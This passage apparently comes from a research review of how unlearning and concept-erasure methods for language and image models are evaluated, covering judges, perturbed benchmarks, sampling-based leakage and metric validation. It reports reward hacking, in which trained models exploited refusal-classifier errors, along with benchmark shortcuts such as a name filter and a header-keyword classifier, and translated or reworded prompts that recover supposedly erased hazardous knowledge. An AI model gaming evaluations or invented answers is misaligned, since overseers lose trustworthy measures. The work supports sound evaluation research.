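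To see which judge was more reliable, Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to sort 400 images by the same rubric. The images came in equal parts from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG, which is a better design than using images from an unedited model alone. They kept the 328 images with at least three votes and used the majority label as the reference. Qwen3-VL matched that label on 62.2% of images, and on 82.6% when "Safe" and "Partial" counted as one class. With those classes merged, agreement ranged from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment, though each topic had only about 40 images.

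Qwen3-VL labelled too many images as full violations. It identified 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it also put 53 of the other 294 in that class. Its precision for the class was therefore only 37.6% (32 of 85), and its specificity was 82%. With these rates, the correction reduces the 25.8% in the table above to about 10%.

For EBSG's 2.6% the correction gives a negative number, because a judge that raises false alarms on 18% of harmless images should flag at least 18% of all images. The error rates are pooled across eight topics and evidently don't hold for EBSG's images in the nudity test. The study by Kil and colleagues supports Qwen3-VL as a rough judge of nudity, but it doesn't report agreement separately for each method, so it doesn't show whether the model is equally accurate on all the methods it ranks.

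A second validation has a similar gap. On 672 image pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge images, Qwen3-VL picked the safer image in 94.7% of the pairs it didn't call a tie. Its accuracy fell to 41.8% when ties counted as errors, so it must have called more than half of the pairs ties. Such frequent ties are a weakness in a judge meant to separate methods that all do fairly well.

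The rubric raises the problem of definitions again. It lists "topless but wearing bottoms" under "Partial", which counts as safe, and "fully exposed breasts" under "Full", which does not. A topless woman in jeans fits both descriptions, but the judge must assign a single label.

Vision-language judges also do not err in a consistent direction. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the vision-language rule was more lenient than NudeNet. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with ImageGuard, a multimodal safety model, in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. On the same nudity-related prompts, ImageGuard flagged 51.0% of the unedited model's images and NudeNet flagged 29.7%. ImageGuard's rate was also higher for all six edited models, and the ranking of the edited models changed, with RECE moving from fifth to second.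 Vision-language judges are thus not interchangeable, and each version needs its own validation.

Judges can differ widely on artistic style. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, name the style of each image. It recognized Van Gogh in 100% of images both before and after an edit by ESD-x. Xiang and colleagues used a classifier trained on WikiArt, which recognized him in 76% of images before an edit by ESD and 2% afterward. The prompts differed, and the version of ESD may have too, but DataIGM gives some reason to suspect the classifier, which missed many generated images in Van Gogh's style.

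GPT-4o may have had the opposite weakness and recognized a famous subject, such as sunflowers, rather than the brushwork. Its scores also seem to come from very few images, since published rates such as 52.63% and 41.17% match 10 out of 19 and 7 out of 17. For Kelly McKernan, a living artist, GPT-4o recognized the style in only 70% of the unedited model's images, so a low score after erasure is weaker evidence that her style was removed than it is for Van Gogh's.

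Model judges that compare methods side by side can exaggerate the differences between them. Kim and colleagues showed people and GPT-5.2 the outputs of four methods and asked which best removed the target while preserving the rest of the image. Both chose Kim and colleagues' own method most often, but GPT-5.2 did so 74.0% of the time, compared with 49.2% for people.

Using a judge to select or check the training data can also make it less independent. Kim and colleagues used ImageGuard to select the nude images from which their model learned what to erase, and then used it as their main measure of success. Xiang and colleagues used the celebrity detector to confirm that none of the replacement faces in their training data resembled Taylor Swift, and then to score the result. In both cases, the edited model learned to avoid the kind of images that its judge recognizes. Any nudity that ImageGuard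 fails to detect was missing from Kim and colleagues' training images and would also be missing from the score.

Evaluators can still use automated judges, which are the only practical way to score tens of thousands of images, but they also need people to label some images from each edited model. These labels are cheap. An evaluator can draw one random sample from the images the judge flagged and another from those it passed, have people label both without knowing which method produced them, and average the rates at which they find the target, weighting each by its group's share of all the images. If a judge flags 20% of a model's images, and people find the target in 10% of the flagged sample and 2% of the other, the estimated rate is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 3.6\%$. This estimate doesn't rely on recall or specificity measured on other models, so it stays valid even when the judge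 errs differently on every model.

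## What happens when the test questions are changed

Even a perfect judge can score only the answers to the questions an evaluator chose. Several groups have measured how much that choice matters by making small changes to a text benchmark and rescoring the same kinds of edited model. Thaker and colleagues kept their changes especially mild. They allowed only coherent questions in the benchmark's language and on its subject, and ruled out optimized prompts, nonsense suffixes and access to the weights. A model that fails under these rules can fail with ordinary users as well as with attackers.

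One objection applies to all such experiments. Language models are sensitive to wording whether or not anyone has edited them, and merely reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change a model's score. To separate the effect of the edit from this general brittleness, evaluators have to put the changed questions to the unedited model too. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be the edited model's scores on the original and the changed questions, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ the unedited model's. The part of the change that comes from the edit is

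$$(E_1 - E_0) - (U_1 - U_0).$$

Many published experiments report only the first bracket.

### One wrong answer replaced

The best-controlled experiment altered questions from MMLU, the general exam that WMDP uses to check what a model has retained after unlearning. Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts the model should forget. They dropped 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The right answers to the remaining questions did not change.

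When the questions were changed, RMU, the representation-scrambling method, lost about 28 points on MMLU as a whole, falling from 57% almost to chance, and nearly 30 points on college biology. It lost less on virology, but only because the edit had already reduced its score there from 52% to 26%. General brittleness explains none of the loss, because the unedited model, Zephyr-7B, generally did better on the changed questions than on the originals, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out. A variant of RMU with extra adversarial training, meant to make the forgetting more robust, scored below chance in every category.

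This is construct underrepresentation, because MMLU seldom mentions the forgotten material and so misses the damage that appears when a harmless question includes it. The changed questions do not cleanly measure biological knowledge either, because a model may retain the answer but fail to produce it once the trigger word appears. How much users would notice depends on how often they type such words. If 2% of their questions contained one, a 28-point loss on those questions would reduce average accuracy by about half a point. The reduction would be far larger for virologists, who use such words more often.

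A follow-up suggests that the problem is specific to RMU's way of forgetting. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who include most of the same researchers, built BLUR, a benchmark in which forgotten and retained material overlap. In one part of it, they replaced a wrong MMLU option with a random term from a long list of keywords. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent and NPO each moved by less than one point. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text, so a hazardous word in a harmless question could plausibly disrupt the model. The loss was smaller than with "SARS-CoV-2", perhaps because many of the listed terms were rarer in the forget data. Hu and colleagues give no result for the unedited model here, but the small changes for gradient ascent and NPO are some evidence that the new options did not themselves make the questions harder.

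### Two questions at once

Every question in TOFU is about a single fictional author. Thaker and colleagues combined two questions, asking first for the name of an author born in Astana, whom the model should forget, and then for the name of one born in Accra, whom it should remember. In their published example, a retrained model gave an uninformative answer about the first author and correctly named the second, Adwoa Ampomah.

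When asked to name a forgotten author and a retained one together, the models either withheld both names or gave both. A model trained with a preference-based method replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it withheld the author it should have kept. ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts) correctly named both, including Nikolai Abilov, the author it was supposed to forget. ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to decide whether each question belongs to the forget set and, if so, corrupts the question's numerical representation so that the model answers badly.

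Across the pairs, overlap with the correct answer about the retained author fell sharply for both methods, mostly because the models refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent held steady, but it started from a lower F1 score on single questions. The single-author questions again underrepresent the construct, because they miss both lost access to the retained author and, in the ECO example, a leak about the forgotten one. The retrained model's success on one pair shows only that the task is possible. Thaker and colleagues did not plot the unedited model's scores on the pairs, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from answering two questions in one reply.

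BLUR extends the idea to more benchmarks. One pair asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then, as the retained question, what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. The score is ROUGE-L recall against the unedited model's answer to the retained question alone. For NPO, this score fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on the Harry Potter pairs, from 0.19 to 0.06 on WMDP and from 0.19 to 0.05 on RWKU.

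These drops are hard to interpret because the unedited model has no overlap score for the pairs, and that score would surely be below 1. Hu and colleagues print the unedited model's answers about Euler's theorem. The answer begins with a prime number $p$ and an integer $a$ when the question is asked alone, but with an integer $n$ and its prime factors when the question follows one about a virus. The two answers share few words, so even an unedited model would lose points because its wording changed. This might also explain why gradient ascent, which held steady on Thaker and colleagues' pairs, lost about half its overlap on BLUR's Harry Potter pairs.

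Hu and colleagues include the unedited model in a second measure, perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable. On the Harry Potter material, the unedited model's perplexity was 1.53 for the retained questions and 1.54 for the pairs. For a model edited with the SCRUB method, it was 2.2 for the retained questions and 6.3 for the pairs, so this edit made paired questions harder to answer fluently. On the RWKU pairs, however, the text from the model edited with gradient ascent became more predictable.

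Joined questions are artificial, but forgotten and retained subjects also overlap naturally. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question doesn't clearly belong to either the forgotten or the retained subject.

### High scores without forgetting

A system can also pass a benchmark without losing any knowledge if the benchmark is predictable enough. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the answer with an apology whenever a TOFU question or its answer contains the exact full name of an author to be forgotten. The filter blocked every forget question for the sets of 2 and 10 authors, and 99.7% of them for the set of 20, where one question and answer contained only a surname. It left every retained answer intact.

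If the score is supposed to measure what the model knows, the entire improvement is construct-irrelevant variance, because the filter doesn't change the model. If the score is supposed to measure suppression, the filter did what it should on these questions, and the weakness is construct underrepresentation, because nearly all the questions and answers contain a full name. A user could instead ask what the father of "the author born in Astana" did for a living, and the answer might not name anyone.

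TOFU's main score, forget quality, would not have rewarded this filter. The 0.997 is a refusal rate, but forget quality depends on truth ratios, which are undefined here because the filter gives zero probability to every answer that contains the name. The result is therefore a weaker objection to Maini and colleagues' design than to the later use of TOFU without its retrained model.

ECO's success on WMDP depended on a more obscure clue, the word "college". The standard evaluation software puts a line before each question, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by a subject. The subjects of the retained questions generally included "college", as in "college biology", and those of the hazardous questions did not. ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word and sorted the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's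 accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. This is a nearly pure case of irrelevant variance, because a heading that users would never type determined the score. The finding concerns the first version of the ECO paper.

The classifier had seen benchmark questions in training, and Thaker and colleagues found that this was hard to avoid. When they trained their own classifier on the texts that WMDP supplies, it sorted the test questions no better than chance, because research articles do not resemble exam questions. When they trained it on half of the test questions, it reduced accuracy on unseen biosecurity questions to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%, and lowered accuracy on virology questions less than RMU did. A company could reasonably train such a filter on its users' questions, but the benchmark score measures how well the filter recognizes more questions from the same collection.

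Some WMDP items can also be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study of filtering dangerous texts out of training data, tested three models on the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the biosecurity items, or 31.8%. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only $(1/4)^3 \approx 1.6\%$. The remaining 868 items make up a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

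These shortcuts make the test irrelevantly easy, and they are a further reason to doubt chance as the standard of success. Suppose a model knows no biology but can exploit every shortcut, and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.318 + 0.682 \times 0.25 \approx 49\%.$$

Edited models that score about 30% must then have lost the ability to use most of the shortcuts as well. They may have become worse at multiple-choice tests in general, not only at biosecurity questions. The calculation is rough, because a small model may find fewer shortcuts, and recognizing a plausible biological statement among the options requires some knowledge of biology. Still, an evaluator who reports scores on both subsets can see whether an edit mainly affected the questions that require knowledge.

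### Rephrasing and worked examples

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) changes the form of the test questions but keeps their content. Doshi and Stickland translated the questions, turned them into poems, replaced technical terms with common words, or put five answered questions on an unrelated subject in front of them. They tested RMU and LLMU (a version of gradient ascent) on WMDP and on a broader task in which the model should forget all of biology.

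Doshi and Stickland's largest accuracy gain was 1,750%, for a Llama 3 model edited by LLMU and questioned about cybersecurity in Farsi. The percentage is misleading on its own because accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The edited models often output something other than an option letter, which counts as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report each model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions the model answered.

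| Edited model and change | Accuracy, % | Questions answered, % | Accuracy on those, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama LLMU, biosecurity in Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Llama LLMU, cybersecurity in Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| Zephyr RMU, biosecurity after five law questions | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 |

The whole rise in each row comes from answering more often. Translation got the Llama model to choose a letter more often but didn't make it better at cybersecurity. When the model chose a letter, it was right about as often as the unedited model, which scores 46.6% in English. So LLMU's original low score was mostly irrelevant variance from missing answers, though the edited model may have answered the easier questions.

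The evidence against RMU is weaker. After the five law questions, the model edited by RMU got 35% of the questions it answered right. Doshi and Stickland treat anything below 35% as too close to chance to be useful. None of their changes recovered meaningful knowledge from the Llama model edited by RMU on WMDP. They also tried many changes and published the most effective one for each model, which will look better than a typical change.

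Part of the problem came from how the models were chosen. The target was a score below 20%, which is lower than guessing gives, so the selection tended to favor models that often failed to answer. WMDP's own rule, which always takes the most probable letter, would give these models a score near 25% and hide the missing answers.

Doshi and Stickland did not run the rephrased questions on the unedited models. The missing control matters less here because those models already answered nearly every question and scored between 42% and 71%, so rewording could not have raised their accuracy tenfold.

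### One question, many answers

Most forgetting benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token and so gives the same answer each time it receives a prompt. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. An answer with a 2% probability may never appear in the benchmark, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 128 independent attempts.

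Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the scores of $k$ sampled answers to a question, with 1 for a full leak and 0 for none, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right].$$

When every score is 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ answers leaks. To estimate it, they sample a larger number $n$ of answers, count the $c$ that leak, and calculate

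$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Leak@$k$ is one minus the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ sampled include no leak. If 2 of 10 sampled answers reveal an author's name, leak@1 is 0.2, leak@3 is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$, and leak@5 is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. For graded scores such as ROUGE, the same formula is applied at every threshold and the results are combined.

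On TOFU, 200 answers per question were sampled from a small Llama model meant to forget 20 authors. A natural language inference model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. In the table, the "BLUR" in BLUR-NPO refers to an editing method unrelated to Hu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
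| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained reference, which was never trained on the 20 authors, also "leaks" on 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. These apparent leaks must be good guesses or errors by the judge. For example, one question in the MUSE news data is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

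For influence removal, then, the relevant measure is how far a model's score exceeds the retrained reference. NPO exceeds it by 0.04 with one answer and by 0.12 with 128, so sampling reveals residual knowledge that is barely detectable from a single answer. BLUR-NPO falls below the reference throughout. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers during editing and adds the leaks to the forget set. Its near-zero score is what a company would want for suppression, but it is far from a retrained model's score. Someone who sampled many answers might even identify the correct one because it is a plausible guess that the model never gives.

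A greedy score therefore measures suppression incompletely, because users can ask again. How much leakage it misses depends on the company's sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted each draw to the most probable tokens (a top-p of 0.2), leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of attempts, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. A company can enforce such a limit on its own servers, but not on weights that people download.

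Repeated sampling is less informative with multiple-choice questions. A model that picks among four options at random has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts, so WMDP scores that rise with more samples could result from guessing. The free-form version of the test is therefore more useful. RMU's leakage also grew with sampling in that version, while NPO scored zero because it produced gibberish.

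### What takes the place of the answer

Gibberish, refusals and invented facts can all produce the same low forgetting score. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an edited model consistently acknowledges that it doesn't know. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model edited with RMU invented a description, and one edited with NPO repeated odd tokens.

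Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP's biosecurity questions. A Llama 3 model edited by NPO chose it 71.0% of the time. When they kept the option in last place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about liking the weather in California, the model chose it 71.1% of the time, so it probably wasn't admitting ignorance in the first test. The unedited model chose "I don't know" on 12.1% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 2.4%, so its choices did depend on what the option said.

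In a further test with the options in random order, NPO's two rates fell to 19% and 18%, about what random guessing among five options would give. The earlier high rates had come from avoiding the first four letters. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because two options with different meanings got the same score. The experiment is one of the few in this literature that use the unedited model as a control.

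Teaching a model to refuse can leave its knowledge intact. A refusal-trained Llama model declined 15.0% of open questions, up from 5.9% before the edit, but its multiple-choice accuracy only fell from 71.1% to 70.7%. Refusals can also be unstable. When Gu and colleagues added refusal training to a Zephyr model already edited by RMU, it declined 63% of open questions. When they then asked it whether it was sure it didn't know, only 41% of the refusals remained, or 26% of all the questions. Their own method, ReVa, which pushes a model's activations toward those it has when it answers that it doesn't know, kept 45%.

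A reversal in this follow-up does not necessarily show that the model knows the answer. The model had to reply "Yes" or "No", and "No" counts as a reversal even if the model could not have supplied the answer. The control is also weak because the unedited Zephyr initially refused fewer than 2% of the questions.

The model edited by RMU refused 1.4% of the questions, slightly fewer than the unedited model's 1.9%, so the edit, which removed knowledge or access to it, did not create the model's tendency to answer even when it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues count the resulting invented answers as dishonest, so even a retrained model could fail their test.

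Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, compare such outcomes within a single editing procedure, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. By changing only the reward, they could steer the same model toward different ways of withholding an answer. They did this for ten of RWKU's famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx, with four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

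One reward was for avoiding a list of forbidden words. Another also required avoiding those words but was higher for answers that a classifier did not recognize as refusals. A third was for refusing. After training, GPT-5.6-luna, a language model that was not used in the rewards, labeled answers to 60 new prompts about each person. The table gives medians for the 3-billion-parameter model. An answer can have more than one label, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

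| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Leaks facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic | Useful on the broader topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 0 | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| No forbidden words | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73% | 60% |
| No forbidden words, no refusals | −0.217 | 45% | 32.5% | 95% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0% | 100% | 7% |

The model whose RWKU score improved most still leaked on about a third of the new prompts, while the model that refused everything and leaked nothing improved less. RWKU measures word overlap, so it can't distinguish an answer that omits the expected words from one that omits the facts.

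With a fourth reward, for useful answers on the broader topic, the model leaked on only 1.7% of the prompts and was useful on 98%. It also got the "refuses or avoids" label 82.5% of the time, because that label includes steering away from the subject. When asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, a larger model trained this way discussed taekwondo and martial-arts films. A company might prefer that to a refusal, but a user asking about Lee might not.

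Training also led models to exploit errors in the refusal classifier. One model, rewarded for not refusing, apologized at length and cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security" instead of discussing Marx, which the classifier did not count as a refusal. Another model was rewarded for refusing and answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal.

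The unedited model leaked on nearly every prompt in the new set and refused none, so these behaviors came from the training. The cause of the mismatch with RWKU's score is less clear. The new prompts mostly call for longer answers than RWKU's own probes do, so some of the mismatch may come from the questions rather than from how RWKU scores the answers. Balbastre and colleagues could separate the two by applying their labels to the models' answers to RWKU's probes.

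## Testing the metrics on models that do or do not have the knowledge

Labels on an edited model's answers describe its output but not the knowledge it retains. Researchers who train a model themselves, however, know what data it was trained on. If one model was trained on a set of invented facts and another was not, a metric of knowledge should score the first model higher. This is the strongest way to validate a metric, and it is close to what Borsboom requires for validity.

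### Sixty models with known training data

Dorna and colleagues ran this test on twelve metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, using the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and TOFU's largest forget set (400 questions about 20 authors). They trained 30 models that had the facts about these authors and 30 that did not.

A metric could distinguish the two groups by something other than the facts, such as the format of the training text. To guard against this, they used three kinds of training data for each group. They also trained all 60 models on the other 180 authors.

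| Models with the facts | Models without the facts |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing about the 20 authors |
| The same questions with paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of random celebrities |

The models trained on wrong answers are probably the hardest controls, because their training data included the authors' names and the style of the answers but not the correct facts. For each group of models, with and without the knowledge, Dorna and colleagues trained on three datasets at five learning rates (the size of each training step) and saved each model after 5 and after 10 passes through the data, which gave 30 models per group.

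Every metric was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with higher values for more apparent knowledge. A metric's "faithfulness" is its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. Of the 900 such pairs, ROUGE ranked about 711 correctly (a faithfulness of 0.79) and the truth ratio about 855 (0.95), compared with the 450 expected from guessing.

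With only 60 models, these values are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.91 for ROUGE and 0.89 to 1 for the truth ratio. These intervals are probably too narrow, because pairs of models come from the same training run. The truth ratio's lead over several metrics at 0.92 or 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that it is better than they are.

The design also works for other kinds of metric. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to validate a measure of activations on retrained image classifiers.

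### Extraction strength

The metric that did best overall was extraction strength, which comes from earlier research on memorized text. The evaluator gives the model the question and then more and more of the correct answer, until the model completes the rest exactly. If the answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens and the model needs the first $k^*$ of them, then

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{|y|}.$$

TOFU's answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten words, and this example counts words instead of tokens. A model that produces the whole sentence from the question alone scores 1. A model that needs the first eight words before it adds "Historical Fiction" scores 0.2. A model that would write "Romance" after those eight words, and produces "Fiction" only once the evaluator supplies "Historical", scores 0.1.

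A refusal affects this score less than it affects ROUGE, because a model that answers the bare question with "Sorry, I can't help" may still continue correctly from the middle of the answer. This could explain the metric's good results, though Dorna and colleagues did not test it. But the score counts only exact wording, so a model that knows the genre but phrases the answer differently loses credit.

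Exact memorization, which came second overall, is similar. It is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one.

### Robustness, step by step

Dorna and colleagues also wanted a low score to stay low when someone changes the edited model. They started with about 400 models edited by eight methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost at most 20% of their utility and scored below the cutoff that best separated the original 60 models. A developer relying on that metric might accept these models as having forgotten.

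They then compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits. Compression adds no information about the authors, so a rise in the knowledge score suggests that the earlier low score was misleading. With $m$ for the knowledge score, robustness to compression is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{edited}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{edited}}^{\text{after}}},\ 1\right).$$

In a separate test, they trained the models on the forget set again for one pass. Any model would learn something from this, so they compared the gain with that of the retrained reference:

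$$R = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{edited}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{edited}}^{\text{before}}},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose an edited model's score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 after compression. Then $Q = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8$. Suppose relearning raises its score from 0.20 to 0.70 and the reference's from 0.10 to 0.40. The edited model gained 0.50 and the reference 0.30, so $R = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6$. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, $2(0.8)(0.6)/(0.8+0.6) \approx 0.69$. The overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness, so if the metric's faithfulness is 0.90, its overall score is about 0.78.

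| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
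| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

This table uses a rearranged version of the truth ratio, which divides the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The other three membership-inference tests performed similarly to Min-K%. Two of them had a faithfulness of at least 0.92, but none had a combined robustness above 0.57.

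Extraction strength also did best in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, an earlier comparison of four metrics. That paper judged a metric by how closely its values before an attack correlated with its values afterward. Dorna and colleagues' main addition was to check whether a metric could detect knowledge in the first place, which the earlier paper did not do.

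### A property of the metric or of the models?

The robustness half of this design is much weaker than the faithfulness half. If an edit hides a fact and compression uncovers it, a metric that correctly tracks the model's behavior will be low before compression and high afterward, so it will get a poor robustness score. That penalty is fair if the construct is influence removal, because the first score suggested that the fact was gone. If the construct is suppression, the penalty is unfair, because the metric was right and the edit failed.

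The robustness scores also depend on which models are tested. For compression, Dorna and colleagues used models edited at a low learning rate because compression undoes those edits most effectively. When they stopped excluding models with large utility losses, the same metrics scored lower on robustness to compression. Each metric is also tested on its own selection of models, since the cutoff for "forgotten" differs between metrics.

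Some of the differences may come from how the scores are calculated. $Q$ is 0.5 if the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02, but 0.97 if ROUGE rises by the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.31. ROUGE seldom gets near zero because wrong answers share words with right ones, so this weakness helps keep its robustness score high. The relearning formula has a related problem. If ROUGE rises from 0 to 0.6 for an edited model that refused everything, and from 0.4 to 0.6 for the reference, $R$ is only 0.33, even though both models end at the same score and the edited one may simply have stopped refusing.

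The harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness can also be too high for a metric that is robust but uninformative. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to prevent this, and their example is a metric that always gives the same value. But such a metric has an AUC of 0.5, not 0, so with perfect robustness it would score 0.67 overall, the same as Min-K% and more than two other membership tests. One remedy is to rescale faithfulness to $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$, so that guessing scores zero. Extraction strength would still lead, at about 0.81, but the probability of a paraphrased answer would drop from joint third to roughly last.

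None of the 60 models used to measure faithfulness had been edited. A metric that separates these models might do worse on models that refuse or write nonsense, just as NudeNet's error rates did not carry over to images from erased models. Researchers could test this by adding models that behave in these ways but are still known to have or lack the facts. A model that knows the facts but has an output filter would join the 30 that know them, and a damaged model that never trained on the facts would join the other 30.

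All of the results come from one small model and one dataset of invented people, and the model learned the facts through fine-tuning. This setting may favor extraction strength, because most of the models that have the facts were trained on a fixed set of sentences for 5 or 10 passes. A fact that a large model learned from thousands of differently worded web pages has no single correct wording to extract. Dorna and colleagues say that their findings need to be extended to more setups.

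### Eight methods, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues then used their best metrics to rank editing methods on TOFU. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer, each subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the edited model matches the retrained reference on four membership tests. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors.

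Most of the methods are familiar from earlier comparisons. IdkNLL simply trains the model to say "I do not know". Two versions of DPO use such a reply (IdkDPO) or an invented fact (AltPO) as the preferred answer. The last two columns give the harmonic mean with and without the privacy score.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
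| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving out the privacy score moves gradient difference from last to first, because gradient difference forgets far more than the reference does and only the privacy score penalizes this. The same change moves SimNPO from first to sixth.

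The retrained reference, which defines success, scores only 0.58. Its privacy score is 1.00 and its utility score is 0.99, but its forgetting score is 0.31. The reference never trained on the 20 authors, but it has learned the style of the answers and sometimes ranks the right answer above a wrong one by luck. The forgetting score counts both as knowledge. Without the privacy score, the same formula gives the reference about 0.47, which would place it below six of the eight edited models.

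The two halves of the composite thus measure different constructs. The privacy score is higher when a model is closer to the reference, which is the goal of influence removal, while the forgetting score keeps rising as the knowledge score falls, which fits suppression. If forgetting were also scored by closeness to the reference, SimNPO would be nearly perfect (0.32 against the reference's 0.31) and gradient difference would score far worse.

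The tuning adds to the confusion. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials for each method and picked the best by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would have no retrained model to compute privacy from. This is realistic, but it favors settings that make the model forget too much, which lowers the privacy score.

### The same test for models that read images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images as input. The facts came from MLLMU-Bench, which contains profiles and portraits of fictitious people. Combining six training sets, built on the same plan as before, with five learning rates produced 15 models with the knowledge and 15 without.

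The results differ from those for text. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer, was best overall at 0.950. ROUGE-L came second at 0.921, whereas ROUGE ranked eighth of twelve in the text study. The most faithful metric, at 0.991, was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between a model's truth ratios and those of a reference model trained without the facts. Chen and colleagues did not test extraction strength, so they did not check whether the main finding of the text study holds here.

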